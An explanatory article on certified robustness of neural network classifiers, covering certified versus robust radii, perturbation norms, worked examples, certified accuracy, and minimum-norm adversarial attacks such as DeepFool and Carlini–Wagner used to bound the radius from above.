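# Certified robustness of neural networks: computing how much an input must change before the prediction changes

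## What the certified radius is, and what it is a bound on

Certified robustness is a field of machine learning that studies proofs that a classifier's prediction will stay the same if its input changes by less than a given amount, called the certified radius. If a neural network labels a photograph "cat" with a certified radius of 0.5, then no alteration smaller than 0.5, on an agreed measure of size, will change the label. Researchers began seeking such proofs in the 2010s, after they found that accurate networks misclassify images with changes too slight for a person to notice. Many defences followed, but stronger attacks broke many of them. A proof covers every alteration up to the stated size, including those that no one has tried.

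The certified radius of an input is a proven lower bound on the distance from that input to the nearest change of label. For most networks, nobody can compute the true distance in a reasonable time. How far the bound falls below it depends on the method of proof as well as on the network, so the certified radius is not a measurement of the network alone.

### Scores, margins and norms

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel intensities, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network computes a score for each class, F₁(x), F₂(x) and so on, and returns the class with the highest score, written f(x) = argmaxᵢ Fᵢ(x). The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class, so scores of 7, 4 and 1 give a margin of 3. If the input changes but the margin is still measured for the original class, it is zero where another class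 ties with that class and negative where another class scores higher. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two scores tie.

A perturbation is a change δ added to x, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. A perturbation's size can differ greatly between norms. Brightening all 784 pixels of a small image by 0.1 has size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1, while brightening a single pixel by 0.1 has size 0.1 in all three. A perturbation's ℓ∞ norm is never larger than its ℓ2 norm, and its ℓ2 norm is never larger than its ℓ1 norm, so the distances to the boundary in the three norms follow the same order.

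### Adversarial examples

Two groups arrived at the subject independently in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented at a conference in 2013). Each detector computed a continuous score and called a file malicious if the score was zero or above. The attacker could move a malicious file by at most a distance d_max, and used gradient descent to make the score as low as possible within that limit. If the score fell only just below zero, the defender could undo the attack by lowering the threshold slightly.

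In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest ℓ2 change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". One of their networks had a test error of 1.64% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. An average distortion of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, with intensities from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Over 784 pixels, that is an ℓ2 norm of about 1.6. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, many times larger, made the digits hardly readable but still left about half of them correctly classified, so testing with random noise reveals little about the worst case.

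Depth did not fully explain the vulnerability either, since a plain linear classifier in the same experiments failed at an average distortion of 0.062, almost the same figure. A much more heavily regularised linear classifier failed at 0.14, but it misclassified 20% of the unmodified test digits.

### The robust radius and the certified radius

The search that Szegedy and colleagues set up leads directly to the central definition. The robust radius at x is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction to any other class:

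R(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) }

The definition uses an infimum rather than a minimum because the classes tie at the boundary, where the label may not yet have changed although any further step would change it. *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition with the ℓ∞ norm, and *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) uses it with ℓ2. Both also set the radius to zero wherever the classifier gets the label wrong. This convention is useful for scoring a test set, but it combines whether a prediction is stable with whether it is right. These are easier to think about separately, with R(x) as the distance to the boundary whatever the true label is.

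A certified radius is any number r proven to satisfy r ≤ R(x), so every perturbation smaller than r leaves the prediction unchanged. For a fixed norm, an input has only one robust radius, R(x), but different proof methods can give different certified radii. Zero is always a valid certified radius, but a useless one. *CNN-Cert* (2018) calls R(x) the "minimum adversarial distortion" and r the "certified lower bound". Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call R(x) the "maximal safe radius".

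Other authors are less careful, so a reader has to check which quantity each paper means. *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) uses "certified robustness radius" for the largest size at which no perturbation changes the label. This is the robust radius, which the paper approximates without proving a bound. *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (2024) introduces the certified radius as the minimum norm of a perturbation that meets certain boundary conditions. This reads like a definition of the robust radius, but the formula that follows is a lower bound. In *RRISE* (2026), "true radius" refers to the value a noise-based certificate would have if the relevant probabilities were known exactly, which can be smaller than the actual distance to the boundary.

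If one network has a certified radius of 0.1 at some input and another has 0.3, the second may be more robust, or the method of proof may simply suit its architecture better. A certified radius of 0.1 also does not imply that an adversarial example exists at 0.11. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes certified radii as the largest radius at which the prediction is "provably invariant", where "provably" means that the number depends on what a given method can prove.

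### Bounds from both sides

A successful attack supplies the bound that a proof cannot. If somebody exhibits an adversarial example at distance u from x, the smallest successful perturbation is no larger than u, so the true value lies between the two:

r ≤ R(x) ≤ u

An unsuccessful attack gives no bound. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) observe in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, it shows only that a specific attack found no adversarial example.

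In practice the interval is often wide. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) computed both ends for ten MNIST digits in the ℓ∞ norm. For networks with ordinary training, or with training on adversarial examples, the attack succeeded at distances 1.5 to 5 times the certified bounds. For networks trained using a certification method, the factor was below 1.5. Ten digits is a small sample, but *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) also found a wide interval, for a network that outputs a number instead of a class. On a rotation task built from MNIST, the attack's radius was on average 3.4 times the certified one over 82 inputs. The average leaves out 18 other inputs on which the attack found nothing within its search limit. Those may well be the inputs with the widest gaps, so 3.4 could be an underestimate.

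If the closest adversarial example found is 3.4 times as far away as the certified radius, the proof may be loose, or the attack may have missed a closer example. Only a better proof or a better attack can settle which. The comparison can also catch mistakes, because a certified radius larger than the distance to a known adversarial example must be wrong.

### The linear case, where the two radii coincide

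For a linear classifier with two classes the gap disappears. Let the score be w·x + b, with one class on the positive side of zero and the other on the negative side. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ in absolute value. The sign cannot flip while ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ is less than |w·x + b|. Moving straight towards the boundary, along w or against it, achieves the full change that the inequality allows, so no larger radius would be correct. Hence

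R(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (2, 1), the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. The length of w is also 5, so the robust radius is 5/5 = 1. The perturbation (−0.6, −0.8) has length 1 and moves x to (1.4, 0.2), where the score is 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0.

The same argument works for other norms, with a different divisor. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general formula, in which the divisor for the ℓ∞ radius is the sum of the absolute weights. For ℓ1, the divisor is the largest absolute weight.

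| Norm of the perturbation | Divisor for w = (3, 4) | Robust radius at (2, 1) | A nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 1.25 | (2, −0.25) |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 1 | (1.4, 0.2) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | about 0.71 | about (1.29, 0.29) |

With more than two classes, the predicted class y has a separate boundary with each other class k. The input's ℓ2 distance to that boundary is the score of y minus the score of k, divided by ‖w_y − w_k‖₂, and the robust radius is the smallest of these distances. The class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest boundary. For example, a class that scores 1 below y is at distance 2 if the weight difference has length 0.5, while a class that scores 2 below y is at distance 0.5 if the length is 4.

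The division also explains why a large margin alone doesn't show that an input is far from the boundary. Multiplying w and b by ten multiplies the score by ten but leaves the boundary where it was. Deep networks can also have a large margin close to the boundary. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks whose scores can change only at a limited rate, plots the margin around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. For an ordinary network, a ResNet-56, the margin fell from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A rate-limited network had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

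### A two-neuron network

The smallest useful step beyond the linear case adds two hidden neurons. ReLU, the most common non-linear function in neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a classifier with two inputs and two classes, A and B, in which the score of A minus the score of B is

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The prediction is A where g is positive and B where it is negative. The two neurons are the same as those in the first layer of Kwiatkowska and Zhang's worked example. At x = (0, 0) both neurons output zero, the margin is 1, and the prediction is A.

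To find the robust radius at the origin by hand, note that ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) always equals the largest of 0, a, b and a + b. Here a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, so a + b = 2x₁ and

g(x) = 1 − max(0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, 2x₁)

The prediction is A exactly when x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁ are all below 1. The region of class A is therefore bounded by three lines, and the linear formula gives the distance from the origin to each. In ℓ2, the distance is 1/√2, about 0.71, for the lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ − x₂ = 1, and 1/2 for the line 2x₁ = 1. In ℓ∞, it is 1/2 for all three. The smallest distance is thus 1/2 in both norms. The point (0.5, 0) is at that distance from the origin and on the boundary, since g(0.5, 0) = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. At (0.51, 0), the margin is −0.02 and the prediction is B. The robust radius is therefore 1/2 in both norms.

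Weaker methods would give looser bounds on the robust radius R, which is 0.5 in this example. An attacker who searched only along the second axis would first succeed just beyond (0, 1) and correctly conclude that R ≤ 1, but this bound is twice the true radius. A proof that reached only 0.25 would establish a correct certified radius, at half the true value. The hand calculation was feasible because two neurons produce only four linear pieces. Each additional neuron can double the number of pieces, and computing the robust radius exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general.

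### Certified accuracy

Each certified radius applies to one input, so comparing classifiers requires a measure over a whole test set. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Zhai and colleagues divide the remaining inputs into those the classifier mislabels and those it labels correctly but with a certified radius below ε.

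In 2019, Cohen and colleagues tested a classifier that takes a majority vote over a network's predictions for noisy copies of an image. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, one version labelled 57% of the test images correctly. Its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, meaning the share of images both labelled correctly and certified to at least that radius, was 37%. (A perturbation of norm 1.0 can change one pixel value by the full 255 levels, or a thousand of them by 8 levels each.) Of the remaining images, 43% of the test set were mislabelled, and 20% were labelled correctly but had too small a certified radius.

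Certified accuracy does not measure how many images in that last group have an adversarial example within 1.0. Because the certified radius never exceeds the robust radius, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust at ε. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the same share, so the true share lies between the two, just as the robust radius of a single input lies between its lower and upper bounds.

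### Stable, correct, robust, certifiable

Certified accuracy includes a check against the true label because the certificate does not depend on that label. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network confidently misclassifies an image, the certificate only guarantees that the prediction stays wrong throughout the surrounding region. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything has a provably infinite robust radius at every input, but it is right only about cats. Certifying correctness would require the true label at prediction time, which no existing method has.

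Stable predictions do seem more likely to be correct. *RAT* (2025) used the robust radius as a confidence score for detecting misclassified inputs, on the reasoning that inputs near the decision boundary deserve less trust, and found that it outperformed other common confidence measures on many benchmarks. A large radius is therefore some evidence that a prediction is right, but not proof.

Robustness and certifiability are likewise different properties, and a classifier can have either without the other. The formula above certifies any linear classifier, but all the certified radii are tiny if the decision boundary runs close to the data. A network may also be very hard to fool even though no known method can prove it at a useful radius. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Brau and colleagues cite, the strongest in empirical tests was trained on 300 million generated images and reaches 74%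 accuracy under attack, but none of that accuracy is certified.

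## Choosing the perturbations and the kind of guarantee

To interpret a certified radius of 0.5, a reader needs to know which norm measures the perturbation, what units the inputs are in, and whether the proof covers the original network or a modified version of it.

### What a radius allows in an image

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide these levels by 255 so that inputs run from 0 to 1, but often still write a radius as a fraction of 255. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows every colour value in the image to move by up to 8 levels at once. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows a single value to move by 36 levels, but only if all the others stay fixed. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes d = 3,072 values. If they all move by the same amount, the same ℓ2 radius allows each about 0.65 of a level.

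| Radius on CIFAR-10 | Largest change to one value alone | Largest equal change to all 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 8 levels | 8 levels |
| 36/255 in ℓ2 | 36 levels | 0.65 levels |
| 0.5 in ℓ2 | 127.5 levels | 2.3 levels |

The last column follows from an inequality that converts one norm to the other:

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞

The squared ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is a sum of d squares, each at most the square of the largest change, so the ℓ2 norm is at most √d times the ℓ∞ norm. The two sides are equal when every coordinate changes by the same amount, so no smaller factor would always work. A certified ℓ2 radius of r therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d. For CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 and √d ≈ 55.4, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.5/55.4 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3/255. Conversely, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, guarantees an ℓ2 radius of the same size.

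Papers often use an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 side by side for CIFAR-10, as *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) does for its attacks, but the two are far from equivalent. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reported a best certified accuracy of 63% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, but only 25% at 1.75. Conversion can work well for smaller radii. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of only 0.435, at which Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of the test images. The best earlier result in their comparison, which included methods designed for ℓ∞, was 63.8%.

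The ℓ2 radius of 36/255 for CIFAR-10 comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), which chose ℓ2 balls with roughly the same volume as the ℓ∞ balls in its other experiments, using the formula ε₂ = √(d/π) ε∞. For MNIST, where d = 784, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 becomes 1.58. For CIFAR-10, the paper converts 2/255 into 36/255, but the formula gives this only if d is 1,024, the number of pixels. With all 3,072 colour values, it gives about 62.5/255. Equal volume does not mean that one ball contains the other, and a certificate for 36/255 in ℓ2 guarantees only 0.65/255 in ℓ∞.

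### Putting inputs on a known scale

The numerical size of a perturbation depends on the scale of the pixel values. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) gives its ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 as "255 (or 1)", depending on whether pixel values run to 255 or to 1. A reader who missed the convention could misread the budget by a factor of 255.

A radius is also easy to misread when the inputs are standardised. Many networks subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation before the first layer. In *ProCerDCL* (2026), which tests compiled networks by random sampling, the valid range of an MNIST pixel is 3.25 standardised units wide. A radius of 0.325 in those units is a tenth of the range, or 0.1 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Each channel of a colour image may have its own standard deviation. A ball in standardised units is then stretched by different amounts along different channels,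 and no single factor converts its radius exactly. It is safer to define the perturbation on the original pixels and treat the standardisation as part of the network. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, places all inputs between 0 and 1.

### Verifying one radius or searching for the largest

Once the norm and scale are fixed, one can check whether the prediction at x stays the same for every perturbation up to a given ε or, more broadly, find the largest ε for which a method can prove this. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) formulates the first task as a minimisation, finding the smallest margin anywhere in the ball and checking that it is positive. One such check per test image is enough to compute certified accuracy at ε. Brau and colleagues call the first task verification, and use "certification" for returning a radius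 along with the prediction.

Any verifier for a fixed ε can also search for a radius, because a prediction that is stable throughout a ball is stable throughout every smaller ball. The search, called bisection, starts with an interval from zero to some distance at which an adversarial example is known, and tests the midpoint. A proof of robustness raises the lower end to the midpoint, while a counterexample lowers the upper end. For the two-neuron network of the previous section, whose robust radius at the origin is 0.5, a search that starts with a known adversarial example at 0.9 proceeds as follows:

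| ε tested | Answer | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | robust | 0.45 to 0.9 |
| 0.675 | counterexample | 0.45 to 0.675 |
| 0.563 | counterexample | 0.45 to 0.563 |
| 0.506 | counterexample | 0.45 to 0.506 |
| 0.478 | robust | 0.478 to 0.506 |

Each query halves the interval, so ten queries would narrow it to less than 0.001.

The hardest of the ten queries come last, because bisection closes in on the radius where the answer changes from robust to not robust. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tested a grid of radii for each image, with a limit of one hour per query, and timeouts were especially common near that change. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) searched for the radius of each of 1,000 MNIST images to a precision of 0.001, on a small fully connected network.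 The standard search finished within the time limit for only 160 of them. They then let each query reuse what the verifier had ruled out at larger radii, since it is also ruled out at any smaller radius. This cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the count to 185, but the search still did not finish for more than four-fifths of the images.

Bisection also works with a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown", but the upper end of the search interval is then not a bound on the robust radius, because a failed proof doesn't show that a counterexample exists. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) uses such a search and returns the largest radius its verifier proved, which is still valid. Searches that compute with rounded numbers can also keep the result valid by underestimating the radius, as *Certified Robustness under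 Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) does with a user-set tolerance.

### How strong the guarantee is

A certification method must be sound, which means that it never certifies a radius larger than the true one. Some methods are also complete, which means that, given enough time, they either prove robustness at ε or return a counterexample. Many useful methods are incomplete and may fail to prove robustness even when the network is robust. As Li and colleagues explain, soundness rules out false positives and completeness rules out false negatives.

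Complete methods can take a long time to run because computing the exact radius is NP-hard. Approximating the radius is also hard. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any constant fraction of the exact radius, such as a half or a hundredth, on every network. Such a method may still come close on many networks, especially those trained to suit it.

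Soundness can hold with certainty or only with high probability. Deterministic methods never certify a non-robust input, at least in exact arithmetic. Probabilistic methods can issue a false certificate if their random samples are unlucky. Salman and colleagues limit the chance of this to 0.1% for each input, which permits up to ten false certificates on average over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The 0.1% is a limit on errors from sampling, not the share of perturbations that change the prediction.

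It also matters which classifier the guarantee covers. Someone who has already deployed a network may want a proof about that exact network. Randomized smoothing, the majority-vote method mentioned earlier, guarantees only the voting version's predictions, so the user has to deploy that version and run the network many times for each prediction. Lipschitz-bounded networks don't need a vote, but their designers must build in a limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes.

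These distinctions narrow the choice among the four main families of method:

| Need | Family | Guarantee | Classifier certified | Typical norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A definite yes or no for a small network | Complete verification | Complete, deterministic | The given network | ℓ∞ |
| A quicker lower bound for an existing network | Bound propagation | Incomplete, deterministic | The given network | ℓ∞ |
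| A radius with every prediction, at little extra cost | Lipschitz-bounded networks | Usually incomplete, deterministic | A network built for the purpose | ℓ2 |
| A certificate for a large network of any design | Randomized smoothing | Incomplete, probabilistic | A smoothed version of the network | ℓ2 |

The families also differ in the size of problem they can handle. In the survey by Li and colleagues, complete methods reached CIFAR-10, deterministic incomplete methods reached Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), and only smoothing reached the full ImageNet. Lipschitz-bounded networks have since scaled further. Brau and colleagues cite a deterministic certification method for ImageNet from 2023 and Lipschitz-bounded models with billions of parameters from 2026.

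### The objection to norm balls

All of this assumes that a ball around the input is the right set of perturbations, which critics doubt, partly because real attackers have no reason to stay inside one. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a real traffic sign whose digit 3 somebody had altered. Such a change affects few pixels but alters them strongly, so it lies far outside a small ℓ∞ ball. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) found no concrete security scenario that required attackers to keep to small norm-bounded changes. It also observed that the best defences within a norm ball did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

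The ball can also contain inputs that should get a different label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Random noise of the same norm was imperceptible. A classifier that labels the original photograph correctly and is robust at that radius must therefore label the pineapple a goldfinch. A better distance measure would avoid this problem by placing every image closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. But anyone who had such a measure could classify perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example, so finding it is as hard as solving the original task.

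To see whether this happens in practice, Tramèr and colleagues examined an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. That radius is very large, since it allows black (0) to become 0.4 and white (1) to become 0.6, and at 0.5 an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey. They altered 100 test digits automatically, moving each towards a similar-looking training image of another class, and one of them edited another 50 by hand. No pixel changed by more than 0.4. Forty people labelled the results. At least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

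The network gave the original label for 96 of the 100 automatically generated examples, as its certificates required, but agreed with the human labels on only 63% of them. It agreed with the human labels on 12% of the handmade examples, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this problem because MNIST consists of clean, centred digits and contains few ambiguous images that fall between digits.

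The experiment does not invalidate the proof, as Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge. The proof established that the network's answer would not change, and it did not. The mistake was to assume that the correct answer would also stay the same. That assumption is much safer at smaller radii. For CIFAR-10, the perturbations they cite as able to change what people see have ℓ∞ sizes of 25/255 and 32/255, well above the usual 8/255. But a small radius does not fully solve the problem. Among the MNIST networks they trained on adversarial examples, even those trained with radii below 0.1 did worse on the label-changing images than an undefended network. This drop in performance comes from training for robustness, and certifying a network after training does not add to it.

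The complaint about realistic attackers is harder to answer, since a certificate for a small ball does not protect against an altered road sign. But the certificate is a claim precise enough for others to check, compare and refute. Even according to *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, quantifiable rules have made follow-up research easier, though researchers should state where those rules apply. Failure inside a small ball is also informative, because an attacker with more freedom can use the same perturbation.

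A certificate can also cover sets of perturbations other than a ball around the whole image. *ProCerDCL* let only the nine pixels in the top-left corner of an MNIST image vary, and for more than 80% of the images the resulting radius exceeded the entire valid pixel range. The method relies on random sampling, so this guarantee is weaker than a worst-case proof. Other researchers have derived certificates for rotations, edits to text and inputs of mixed type. In each case, someone must still decide which changes should leave the prediction unchanged.

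## Finding an upper bound by attack

A successful attack caps the radius that any sound method can certify, so it makes sense to try an attack before attempting a proof. An attack usually takes much less computation than a proof, and its result is easy to check by running the network on the altered input and measuring the perturbation.

Some attacks fix a perturbation size ε and search for an adversarial example within it. Minimum-norm attacks instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so they estimate the robust radius R(x) directly. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that one run of a minimum-norm attack also gives the accuracy under attack for every ε.

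Most attacks use the gradient of the margin, which lists how fast the margin changes as each input coordinate changes. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes this gradient with little computation.

### DeepFool: repeated linearisation

DeepFool treats the network as a linear classifier, one step at a time. At the current point x it replaces the margin g with its tangent, and moves to the nearest point where the tangent is zero:

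step = −g(x) ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₂²

The length of this step is |g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖₂, the formula for the exact distance to a linear classifier's decision boundary, with the gradient in place of the weights. A neural network is not linear, so the new point may not lie on the decision boundary. The algorithm linearises again there and repeats until the label changes. With several classes, each step goes towards the nearest linearised boundary. The steps often converge to a point on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the total perturbation by 2% to cross it.

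On one MNIST network, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image and found perturbations that averaged 20% of the image's ℓ2 norm. The method of Szegedy and colleagues took over 4 seconds and averaged 25%. But DeepFool is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

The two-neuron network from the first section shows why. Its margin is g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its robust radius at the origin is 0.5. ReLU has a kink at zero, where software conventionally sets the slope to zero. Both neurons are at their kink at the origin, so the gradient there is zero and DeepFool has no direction to follow. The usual remedy is to start from a slightly different point, but the result depends on which one:

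| Starting point | Active neurons | Gradient of g | One step leads to | Distance from the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | (0, 0) | nowhere | none found |
| (0.1, 0) | both | (−2, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| (0, 0.1) | first only | (−1, −1) | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.71 |
| (−0.1, 0) | none | (0, 0) | nowhere | none found |

At (0.1, 0), the margin is 0.8 and the gradient has length 2, so the step has length 0.4 and ends on the boundary at (0.5, 0). Stretching the whole perturbation from the origin by 2% gives (0.51, 0), where the label is B. Starting from (0, 0.1), the attack also reaches the boundary, but its bound of 0.71 is 42% too large.

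### Carlini–Wagner: a penalty for failing

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, combined the two aims of a small perturbation and a changed label into one quantity to minimise. For the ℓ2 norm, it is

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(g(x + δ), 0)

where g is the amount by which the best other class outscores the class that the attacker wants. With only two classes, this is just the margin. The second term is a penalty that disappears once the attack succeeds, and the constant c sets its weight.

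In the two-neuron example, the objective for a perturbation (δ₁, 0) with δ₁ between 0 and 0.5 is δ₁² + c(1 − 2δ₁), which is smallest at δ₁ = c. With c = 0.3, the search therefore ends at (0.3, 0), short of the boundary. It reaches the boundary at (0.5, 0) when c is at least 0.5. A large c has a drawback on real networks, because the first steps mostly work toward changing the label and do little to keep the perturbation small. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that works. When they compared versions of the attack, they used 20 rounds of binary search, with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each round.

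Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, so the attack searches over a new variable w and sets each pixel to ½(tanh(w) + 1), which cannot leave that range. Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, so the attack restarts from several random points, none farther from the original image than the closest adversarial example found so far.

Carlini and Wagner also compared seven penalties, and the average perturbation was three times as large with the worst as with the best. The worst was cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which earlier work had most often recommended.

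### Moving along the boundary

The binary search over c makes the Carlini–Wagner attack slow. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) of Pintor and colleagues avoids it by adjusting a size limit ε during a single run. Each iteration has two parts:

1. If the current input is adversarial, FMN lowers ε by a small percentage. If it is not, FMN raises ε, using DeepFool's linear estimate of the distance until it has found a first adversarial example and a small percentage after that.
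2. FMN then moves the perturbation along the gradient to reduce the margin, shrinks it back to size ε if it has become too large, and clips the pixels to their valid range.

The input moves back and forth across the boundary, and the percentage decreases over the run to make these crossings smaller. FMN keeps the smallest successful perturbation. It often came within 10% of its final result after 10 to 30 queries to the network, although it needed hundreds for some defended networks. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later version that tunes the attack's settings, starts with no size limit to allow a freer search in the first steps.

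An attack can also avoid a stall by starting on the far side of the boundary, because it then doesn't need the gradient at the original input. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) starts from any misclassified input, however distant, uses binary search to find the boundary between it and the original, and then follows the boundary towards the original. In the two-neuron example, where the gradient at the origin is zero, the attack could start at (1, 0.2), which has label B. The line from there to the origin crosses the boundary at (0.5, 0.1), which is 0.51 from the origin, and following the boundary down leads to (0.5, 0).

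### How close attacks come to the exact minimum

Recent comparisons mostly measure attacks against one another. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, with the same query limit for each. It scores each attack from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the attack matched the smallest perturbation found by any of them on every image. Only a few attacks clearly outperformed the rest, and different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results. A score of 1 doesn't prove that an attack found the smallest possible perturbations, because all the attacks could have missed a closer example. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines minimum-norm attacks into ensembles. It aims some runs at particular wrong classes to steer the search, but accepts any misclassification that results.

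For small networks, the distances found by attacks can be compared with the exact minimum. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, ran seven simple attacks, including DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, on about 2,300 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and computed the exact ℓ∞ minimum by integer programming. The closest example from the seven attacks was on average 4.1% farther away than the exact minimum on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. A faster version of the attacks did about as well and took about eight hours on one desktop computer, while the full experiment with the exact solver used about 45,000 processor-core hours.

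These figures are encouraging, but the networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, and the averages leave out the 12% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images for which the solver did not find the exact minimum. The attacks may have done worse on those images.

Attacks can be much less accurate on networks trained for certification. Pintor and colleagues gave each attack at least ten tries per image and compared the median ℓ2 distances. On an undefended MNIST network, five attacks had similar medians, from 1.41 to 1.49. On a network trained with a certification method, four attacks had medians of 0.79, 0.94, 1.61 and 2.97, and the paper gives no figure for Carlini–Wagner. When each attack had to use the same settings for all images, the medians ranged from 1.15 to 16.30, so using only the attack with the largest median would have overestimated the typical distance by a factor of at least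 14. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the inputs cause the problem. It also depends on the norm. With individual tuning, the ℓ∞ medians on the same network were all between 0.40 and 0.42.

### CLEVER: an estimate from sampled gradients

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score that does not depend on any attack. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the margin g within some ball around x, meaning the most the margin can change per unit of change in the input. A perturbation of size r within the ball can then lower the margin by at most L·r, so the label cannot change within a distance of g(x)/L, as long as that distance does not exceed the ball's radius. If L were known, g(x)/L would be a certified radius. L equals the largest gradient norm in the ball, but no one can check the gradient at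 every point.

Their method, CLEVER, estimates L by sampling. It computes the gradient at 1,024 random points in a ball of radius 5, records the largest norm, and repeats this 500 times. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the distribution of such maxima can approach only three families as samples grow. CLEVER fits one of them, the reverse Weibull distribution, and uses its finite upper end as the estimate of L. The estimate can therefore exceed every norm in the sample. With more than two classes, CLEVER repeats the procedure for each other class and returns the smallest score.

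In the two-neuron example, the ℓ2 norm of the gradient is 2 where both neurons are active, √2 where one is, and 0 where neither is. The score equals the true radius, 1/2, if the sample includes a point where both neurons are active. Otherwise it is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is too high. The fitted distribution would not correct this, because every batch would have the same maximum, leaving nothing to extrapolate from.

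Random samples are very unlikely to miss that region here, since it fills a quarter of the ball. Larger networks can have much smaller steep regions. If the gradient were steepest only where 30 neurons were all active, and each was independently active in half of the ball, the region would fill about a billionth of the ball. CLEVER's 512,000 samples would almost certainly miss it.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

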